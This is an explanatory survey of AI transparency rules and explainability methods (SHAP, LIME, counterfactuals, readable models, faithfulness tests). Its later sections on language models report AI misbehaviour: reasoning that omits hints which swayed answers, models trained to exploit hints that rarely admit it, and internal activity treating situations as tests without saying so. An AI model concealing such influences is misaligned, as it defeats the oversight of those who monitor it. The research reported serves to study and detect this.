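Disclosure is often proposed as a remedy. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) found that transparency provisions were the most common policy instrument in the documents it examined. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies and found that transparency was the only topic with more recommendations than problems.

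Under the definition Chappidi and colleagues use, accountability means that one party owes an account of its actions and another can examine that account and respond effectively. A company that posts a summary nobody can check or act on is somewhat transparent, but it isn't accountable. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between transparency and accountability.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires companies to disclose. For example, an illustrator who wants to know if her drawings were used to train a company's model needs a search of the training data that returns yes or no. AB 2013 does not provide one.

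| Purpose | Minimum disclosure | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product trained without personal data | A statement on whether the data include any | Yes |
| Find out whether the data include a particular person or work | A yes-or-no search of the data | No |
| Check whether the data represent the population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
| Choose a product whose data workers had fair pay | Details of who did the work and what they earned | No |

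*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* makes the same criticism of newer proposals. A European Parliament report calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work that developers used, which would answer the illustrator's question. But none of the instruments would require a developer to measure how much a particular work influenced the model's output, which could matter when a court decides what the illustrator is owed.

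The enforcement gap concerns whether companies comply and whether their disclosures are true. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, so California will probably rely on its general unfair competition law, which carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaches of Article 50, by contrast, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that admits to using copyrighted books also helps the authors sue, so it may find it cheaper to disclose nothing and pay a small fine.

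AI disclosures are usually modeled on US food labels, but making a label mandatory may do little to ensure that it is accurate. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Training data is harder to test than food, because outsiders with only the finished model usually can't determine what data it was trained on.

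Even a court may struggle to get a reliable account of what a model was trained on. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge said the idea that there were only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

The impact gap remains even if disclosures are detailed and true. Most consumers won't read a long account of data processing, and those who do may find that every good model relies on the same practices. Companies may also comply with a disclosure rule without improving their practices. After the US required food makers to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since makers risked little by over-reporting it. An AI developer could likewise declare that its data may contain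 personal information and change nothing else.

### When every disclosure is true

A company can also mislead people without making a false statement. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank refuses someone credit, she sues, and the bank then trains 200 equally accurate models to defend its decision. Even if 150 of them would have approved her, the bank can present one of the 50 that would have refused her. Everything it discloses about that model may be true, but the court won't learn about the other 199.

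A bank could also train one model and then edit its internal numbers to change the result for one person. The team tried this on four public datasets, including COMPAS and a set of home-equity credit applications. They could reverse the decision for all but one of the people they tested, while leaving almost everyone else's prediction unchanged. The model's error (the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes) stayed within 1% of the reference model's.

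Whether an auditor catches either trick depends on what the developer has to hand over.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus the ability to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| The above, plus a plan registered before training | Caught | Caught |

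An auditor with the data and code can retrain the chosen model and get exactly the same result without learning why the bank chose it. The experiments show that even full access to a finished model may not reveal how it was selected. They do not show how often companies take advantage of this, and a developer willing to lie outright would have easier ways to mislead an auditor. Preregistration, which is common in clinical trials, would commit the bank in advance to a method for selecting a model. Testing the model on several performance measures also helps, but less.

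### How keeping records changes the workplace

Keeping more records can create problems. Chappidi and colleagues call it "accountability capture" when organisations reshape their work to produce the records an oversight regime requires. They surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, that internal and external demands conflicted, and that some employees resisted.

If the bank's log records every time a loan officer overrules the score, a manager could use it to rank the officers. Officers might then stop overruling the score even when it was wrong, so even an accurate log could weaken the human check it was supposed to document. Logs also contain data about applicants and staff, so a bank that records everything to be transparent may intrude on their privacy.

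### The case for disclosure

Defenders of disclosure laws reply that without them, the information stays with the companies. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in a brief supporting California's AB 2013 that large developers control what the public can learn about systems that shape online life, and that disclosure laws help people make decisions as consumers and as citizens (described in its *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). California adds that the summaries the law requires let people compare products and see where biases might come from.

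A disclosure can have an effect even if few people read it. Shen and colleagues, who support transparency despite their criticisms, want laws to equip journalists, researchers and non-profit organisations to interpret technical information for everyone else. Even a vague summary may give an illustrator a dataset's name and a range of dates to investigate. Politicians can also hold a company to its public promises. When Google was late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers questioned the delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing it.

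These replies support disclosure laws in general, convincingly, but they do not justify a badly designed one. Most of the enforcement problems have known remedies, such as a named regulator with enough staff, a standard format and penalties large enough to matter to large companies. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already have a template, a regulator and substantial fines, so the criticism applies less to them than to AB 2013. California's justice department has at least requested money to monitor compliance.

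The specification gap is harder to close because the most useful disclosures are the ones companies most want to keep secret. A search tool would let the illustrator look for her drawings without exposing the whole dataset, but someone with access to the data would still have to check that its answers were correct. Researchers are also developing "canaries", unique content that creators can hide in their work before publishing it. If a model later shows signs of having learned the canary, the creator has evidence that the work was used for training, without relying on the developer's word. This works only if the canary survives the developer's data cleaning and any deliberate attempt to remove it.

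## Explainability: how explanations of a decision are produced

A woman whose loan application a bank has refused wants to know why. A register entry or a summary of training data describes the system only in general. Several methods can produce an explanation of her refusal, but they address slightly different questions, and two of them can give different reasons for the same decision.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

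Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things an explanation could do for an applicant: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change before she applies again. A doctor using a risk score, by contrast, needs to decide whether to rely on it for a particular patient. A developer wants to find out whether the model has learned irrelevant patterns, and a regulator wants to know how it treats people overall.

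*Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) examines a hospital project on a system that classified COVID-19 patients for intensive care. The development team, medical experts, decision-makers and wider audience each needed something different from an explanation. In interviews described in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), people also took up different viewpoints at different times, and wanted explanations both of single cases and of the system as a whole.

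Researchers call an explanation of one decision local and an explanation of a whole model global. They also distinguish models that a person can read directly, such as a short list of rules, from "black boxes" that need a separate method to explain them afterwards. A readable model provides both local and global explanations, because a person can follow the same rules for one case or for all of them. Most of the well-known methods explain black boxes, and the most popular of these is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output.

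### Shapley values

Suppose the bank's score uses only income and debt, and one applicant scores 60, just high enough for a refusal.

| Inputs the model has | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Income only | 30 |
| Debt only | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

How much each input contributes depends on the order in which the model receives them. If the model gets a person's income first, income adds 20 points and debt then adds 30. If it gets debt first, debt adds 10 points and income then adds 40. The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders, so income gets 30 points and debt gets 20, which add up to the full rise of 50.

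The rule comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the people who earned it. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always ½, so

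income: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30

debt: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20

The two Shapley values don't show how the applicant's income and debt interact, which she might want to know. Her income alone adds 20 points and her debt alone adds 10, so the other 20 of the 50 points come from having both. The Shapley value splits those 20 points equally between income and debt. She might conclude that her debt added 20 points, but without it the score would fall by 30.

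### How SHAP approximates them, and why the baseline matters

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations of inputs doubles with every input added. Amsterdam's Smart Check, with 15 inputs, would need 32,768 combinations for each applicant, and a model with 30 inputs would need more than a billion. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of faster methods. Its general version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The weights, which are largest for very small and very large combinations, are chosen so that the regression's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Faster versions exist for particular types of model, such as decision trees.

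A second difficulty is that most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software must fill the gap with a substitute, such as zero, the average value or values from other people's records. This substitute is called the baseline, and every Shapley value is measured against it.

The choice of baseline can change the explanation. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give an example in which a model's prediction is 10 points lower for men. If the data record men as 0 and women as 1, a baseline of zero means "male", and a man's sex gets an attribution of 0. If the codes are swapped, his sex gets −10, although the model and the man are the same. An average baseline removes this dependence on coding, but it compares him with somebody recorded as half male and half female.

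For a lender, choosing a baseline means choosing whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose a simpler score rises by one point for every £1,000 less an applicant earns and by two points for every £1,000 more she owes. One applicant earns £30,000 and owes £12,000.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Points due to income | Points due to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £34,000 | £5,000 | 4 | 14 |
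| Applicants who only just qualified | £42,000 | £11,000 | 12 | 2 |

Her main problem is debt in the first row and income in the second, and both rows are correct. US credit law leaves lenders much the same choice. As Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, lenders must give a refused applicant the principal reasons, in practice up to four, and the official guidance suggests comparing her either with all applicants or with those at or just above the pass mark. The lender may write only "length of residence", without saying whether it was too short.

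When inputs are correlated, stand-in values that ignore the correlation may make the software test the model on unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Choosing values that respect the correlation can instead credit an input the model never uses with influencing the decision, because it is correlated with one the model does use.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three sensible conditions. The credits must add up to the score, a missing input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof applies only once someone has chosen a baseline, which determines how missing inputs are filled in. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variety of possible choices makes the uniqueness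 claim meaningless. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions that differ in this choice. If a bank reports SHAP values without its baseline, the explanation is incomplete.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* A complicated model may behave simply near a single case, so LIME fits a simple model that approximates it there.

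1. Make many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a document.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its predictions.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted predictions, usually a sum over a handful of inputs.
5. Report the inputs in that sum and their weights.

If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

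Explanations may be even more useful to developers. Ribeiro and his co-authors examined a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, but LIME did. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

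LIME's weakness is that someone has to decide how close the altered copies should be to the case being explained. Suppose a loan score jumps when debt passes £20,000 and is flat otherwise, and an applicant owes £25,000. LIME will show that debt has no effect if the copies stay within £1,000 of her debt, but a large effect if they stay within £10,000. Ribeiro and his co-authors accept that there may be no faithful simple explanation if a model is highly irregular even close to the case. The copies are also generated randomly, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies fitting an explanation to them as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

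### Counterfactual explanations

Attributions show how much each factor contributed to a refusal, but they do not tell the applicant what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation does: "You were refused because you earn £30,000. If you had earned £45,000, you would have been offered the loan." Wachter and her co-authors proposed giving people such statements in 2017, while lawyers were arguing over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. A bank could provide them without revealing how its model works.

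To find one, the software starts with the applicant's data, x, and searches for an altered version, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered version and y′ is the score she needs. The first term penalises a score far from y′, and the second, d, penalises large changes. The software raises the weight λ until the altered version's score is close enough to y′.

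The result depends on how d measures a change, because pounds of income and years of employment have no common unit. In a test on law students, Wachter and colleagues first used a plain squared distance. The search barely changed one student's entrance exam score but moved the student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible. They then divided each change by how much that input typically varies between people and added up the results. The new search kept the grade average at 3.7 and changed only the exam score, from 48 to 32.4.

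The same test exposed discrimination, because the smallest change that gave each Black student in the example an average predicted grade included becoming white. The model's prediction must therefore have depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the many changes that could have altered the result.

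The method's main weakness is that a change to an input may not correspond to an action a person can take. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who is told she needs to earn £5,000 more moves to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, so the lender refuses her again. A smaller rise in her old job might have been enough, because her length of employment would have grown while she waited. The lender could avoid such advice only by modelling how people's circumstances change together, which is much harder than finding a nearby input value that would change the decision.

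### Models that people can read

With a readable model, the bank does not need a separate method to find out how the score came about. One example is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft describe in *InterpretML*. For the loan score it would have the form

score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₁₂(income, debt)

f₁ and f₂ are curves that staff can plot and inspect, and f₁₂ is a grid for the pair of inputs. For yes-or-no predictions, a final step turns the total into a probability. During training, the software improves one curve at a time in very small steps, cycling through the inputs repeatedly so that their order does not matter. It can then add the pairs that improve the predictions most.

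For the applicant with a score of 60, such a model could show a base of 10, plus 20 for income, 10 for debt and 20 for the combination of the two. The Shapley values had divided those last 20 points between income and debt.

Readable models can also be accurate. Nori and colleagues compared their explainable boosting machine with standard methods on five datasets, using the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. On credit card fraud it scored 0.975, against 0.981 for XGBoost, a widely used black box. On heart disease it scored 0.916 against XGBoost's 0.870, but the dataset covers only 303 patients, so that lead means little. These are Microsoft's tests of its own model, but Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and also found explainable boosting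 machines among the best at predicting quantities.

Nobody can take in 300 curves at once. Each curve also shows a pattern the model learned from the data, which may not reflect what causes people to default.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation added afterwards "must be wrong" in some cases, because one that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which ones.

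Rudin argues that black boxes are often not significantly more accurate than interpretable models on structured data with meaningful inputs, although accuracy is the usual reason given for using them. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained far more from being able to interpret the results, which led them to errors in the data.

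COMPAS is her main example. It uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules have similar error rates on the Broward County data. The rules predict an arrest within two years if a defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

Staff are also more likely to make mistakes on a long questionnaire. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error. Rudin adds that COMPAS might well be readable if its owner published it, so its opacity comes from trade secrecy rather than mathematical complexity.

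She therefore suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require sellers to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)*, which she wrote with colleagues, recommends readable models "if possible".

The main philosophical reply is that an explanation can be inaccurate and still useful. Physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes, and Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a simplified account of a black box can also produce understanding. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that scientific models need not be strictly true, but wants a way to separate legitimate simplifications from deceptive ones. This matters because an applicant refused by a bank, unlike a physicist who ignores friction,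 doesn't know what the explanation left out.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested explanation methods on 13 real datasets. They turned each explanation back into a model by adding up the effects it assigned to the inputs.

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Readable additive model | 0.900 |
| Model rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
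| Model rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The readable model was somewhat less accurate than the black box, and the SHAP explanations were nearly as informative about the outcome as the readable model was. Selbæk and Hammer interpret this as mild support for keeping the black box and explaining it. But their readable model had no terms for pairs of inputs, which explainable boosting machines can include, so the true gap in accuracy may be smaller. The results are also averages, so they don't rule out a wrong explanation for a particular person.

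Rudin's rule holds up fairly well against these replies because it applies only where the readable model is equally accurate. For a loan score with a few dozen inputs, it seems reasonable to make the seller show that a black box predicts better before anyone discusses how to explain it. The argument is much weaker for tasks such as writing or conversation, where no readable model performs nearly as well.

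### Language models: reading the written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a company uses such a model to screen CVs, the steps might state that the job requires a driving licence and that an applicant does not have one. A recruiter can check both statements. The steps can also affect the result, because the model produces its answer from everything written so far. A justification requested afterwards is weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision, because it cannot have affected that decision.

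The written steps are most informative when a model could not solve the problem without them, which is becoming less common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a step is missing from the written reasoning, that is now weaker evidence that the model did not take it. Researchers also have to test separately whether the steps a model wrote down are the ones that produced its answer.

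### Language models: examining internal activity

The alternative is to examine the model's internal computation. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't interpret directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating activations into sentences using two copies of the model. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction match the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

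Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activity represented the situation as a test although its output never mentioned one, and the team confirmed these findings by other means. The descriptions can also reveal traits the model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. This could help an auditor check whether a chatbot treats women differently, even when users haven't stated their gender.

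Training rewards how closely the numbers match, not whether the sentences are true, so a description may be fluent and partly wrong. A model's activity can also contain information that did not affect the answer. In July 2026, Anthropic published another technique, the J-lens, which focuses on a subset of a model's internal patterns. The company compares these patterns to one theory of conscious thought. According to *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026), many readers mistook this comparison for a claim that the model is conscious.

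None of this fully explains how a language model reaches an answer, and the largest research groups no longer make a full explanation their first aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, explaining a single answer will still require working out how a very large number of neurons combined to produce it.

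A more immediate obstacle is that these methods need the model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet normally cannot see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so a bank that runs one of those models could try the method itself. A bank that rents a closed model has to rely on the model's written reasoning, if the provider shows it, and on whatever else the provider reports.

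## How explanations are tested for truth and usefulness

The reasons a bank gives a refused applicant may not be what raised her risk score, may change if the bank runs the explanation software again, or may be correct but no help to her. Researchers test for these failures separately. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. Stability is the degree to which it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Usefulness is whether it lets a person do something she could not do without it. For example, "We refused you because you scored 60 or more" is faithful and stable for everyone the bank turns down, but not useful to them.

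### Removing inputs to see what mattered

Faithfulness is hard to judge by eye. If a model recognises a car partly by the road underneath it, an explanation that highlights the road is correct but looks wrong. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) therefore proposed two automatic tests for image classifiers, including the deletion test.

1. The explanation method ranks the pixels by importance.
2. The tester blanks out the most important pixels, one batch at a time, and records how probable the model still considers its original answer.
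3. The tester plots this probability against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve.

If the ranking is good, the probability drops quickly and the area is small. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good ranking gives a large area. With one widely used image model, LIME scored 0.122 on deletion and 0.694 on insertion, while the team's own method scored better on both, at 0.108 and 0.727. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still measures faithfulness this way and describes it as common practice.

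The main problem is that a half-blanked photograph is unlike anything the model saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their model classified 76.7% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% when they blanked 90% of the pixels at random. New models trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and most of the original drop probably occurred because the blanked images were unfamiliar to the model.

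One way to test an explanation method is to remove the pixels it ranks as most important from every training and test image, retrain the model from scratch and measure how far its accuracy falls. In this test, three common methods ranked pixels no better than chance, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better. However, the test evaluates retrained models instead of the one in use, and removing an input has no effect if another input carries the same information. The results are therefore better evidence about an explanation method in general than about the explanation given to one applicant.

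The results of deletion and insertion tests also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the replacement value. SHAP's results similarly depend on its baseline. If a test and an explanation method use different replacements, the test may partly measure that difference.

### Why faithfulness tests can contradict each other

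Even without these problems, two reasonable tests can rank the same reasons in opposite orders. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) imagine an applicant who has a short credit history and uses most of her credit limit. Together these add 4 points to her risk score, but either one alone adds nothing. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in her file. The table compares each of her factors with an approved applicant's.

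| Factor | Fall in score if only this factor improves | Rise in score if only this factor is bad | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| High use of credit limit | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The second column tests comprehensiveness, which is how much the output depends on a factor. By this test, her credit history is a better reason than her missed payments. The third column tests sufficiency, which is how much of the output a factor can support alone, and here her credit history ties for last. Both columns are correct, although they rank her credit history differently.

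Shanklin and colleagues compare eight faithfulness measures and conclude that they mostly disagree because an explanation such as "short credit history" is ambiguous. It could mean that the refusal depended on the applicant's credit history, or that this history was sufficient reason to refuse. The tester has to decide which meaning to test before choosing a measure, much as a bank has to choose a fairness criterion before calculating anything.

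Some measures are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes one that checks whether the credits given to the features add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. SHAP's credits add up by design, so passing is no evidence that SHAP has divided the credit among the features correctly.

### Randomisation checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two tests to check whether methods that highlight the important parts of an image meet a much weaker requirement than full faithfulness. If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model has learned something else.

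In the first check, they replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new explanations with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might have the label "shirt", and trained a model until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a model has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its explanations should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

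Simple gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel affects the output, passed both checks, as did GradCAM. Guided backpropagation and a variant of GradCAM that uses it failed. Their pictures hardly changed even when the model's weights were random, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A developer could not use such pictures to find out why a model makes mistakes, however convincing they looked.

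*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation, which had failed earlier, passed when the images were designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate a method on the task at hand, and a pass shows only that the explanation depends in some way on the model.

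### Stability and the disagreement problem

To test stability, the bank can explain the same refusal several times, or change the applicant's income by £10 and explain it again. LIME may give different answers because it alters its copies of the application at random. Using more copies usually reduces this kind of instability but does not make the explanation more faithful to the model.

Explanations should not be perfectly stable across similar cases, because the model's behavior can change sharply between them. If a score jumps when debt passes £20,000, people who owe £19,990 and £20,010 should get different explanations. A tester should therefore compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behavior.

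Another check is whether different methods give the same reasons for a prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and whether each raised or lowered the output. They paid less attention to the exact numbers, which the methods calculate on different scales.

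The researchers turned these concerns into six measures, including feature agreement and rank agreement. If SHAP and LIME each list five main reasons for a refusal, and four appear on both lists, feature agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. If only two of those four have the same position on both lists, rank agreement is 2/5, or 0.4.

One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. On news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely when ranking regions of images, with a correlation of 0.90.

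In a separate online study, about two dozen participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

When explanation methods disagree, none of them is necessarily wrong, because they may measure different things. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since several methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them, so developers can adjust the level of agreement. A dishonest developer can also build explanations that hide the input that mattered.

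### A theorem about SHAP and similar methods

An applicant who reads that debt added 20 points to her score will probably assume that paying off some of it would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this assumption can be wrong. For example, if a score uses only debt, the Shapley value for debt is the applicant's score minus the average score in the comparison group. Suppose she owes £12,000 and the bank could be using either of two models.

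| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score if she owed £11,000 | 55 | 65 |
| Her score, at £12,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Score if she owed £13,000 | 65 | 55 |
| Average score of all applicants | 40 | 40 |

Both models give her debt a credit of 20 points. Under model A, paying off £1,000 would lower her risk score by five points, while under model B it would raise the score by five. The credit is correct in both cases, but it describes how she compares with other applicants, and she wants to know how changing her own debt would affect her score.

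The theorem covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and a popular method for neural networks called integrated gradients. The first property is that the credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. The second is that if the model adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own curve. The theorem also requires the model to be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as most neural networks are.

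Suppose a user sees only the credits and has to decide which of two local behaviours the model has, such as "rises with debt" or "falls with debt". Let sensitivity and specificity be the lowest rates at which she identifies the first and second behaviours correctly, across all the models that might be in use. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the credits guarantee her nothing better than guessing.

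Real models might behave better than the worst case, so the researchers also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These experiments are weaker evidence against using SHAP with other kinds of model, such as decision trees.

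The theorem still allows several options. SHAP correctly measures the effect of a change if the model is linear, and gradients correctly measure the effect of very small changes in any smooth model. The most practical option is to run the model again with the change made. Testing whether an output is sensitive to any of ten inputs could take about 20,000 runs under the researchers' assumptions, but the bank needs only one extra run to check whether paying off £1,000 would help.

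*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which affects even very simple models when their inputs are correlated. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of inputs instead of single inputs. For a lender, this might mean treating several measures of credit history as one reason.

### The hint test for language models

Language models can write out their reasoning. The main test of whether this reasoning is faithful is to introduce something that influences the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

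1. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The tester asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the tester assumes that the hint influenced it.
4. The tester checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the percentage of cases in which a model that switches its answer because of a hint mentions the hint in its explanation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported rates of 25% for the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

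In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found 10,276 answers that had switched to match a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models were not consistently more faithful, but the type of hint mattered a great deal.

| What the hint offered | Share acknowledged |
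|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates do not show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, but Young's hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader. The provider may also have updated the model. Changing the procedure for judging acknowledgement raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same transcripts. The results also do not apply directly to the strongest closed models of late 2026, which are newer and were trained differently.

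In a separate keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A company that shows people only the final answer could therefore leave out the hint's influence even when the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention planted cues more often than ordinary models, which rarely do. However, a model that mentions an obvious cue may still leave out subtler influences. For a recruiter, a more relevant test would be to run a paired-name test and, whenever a new name on the CV changes the recommendation, check whether the reasoning mentions the name.

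### Testing explanations on people

A faithful explanation can still be too long, too technical or irrelevant. To check whether an explanation is useful, testers give two groups of people the same task but show the explanation to only one group. The task depends on who the explanation is for.

| Task | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's output for new cases | Whether people have understood how it behaves |
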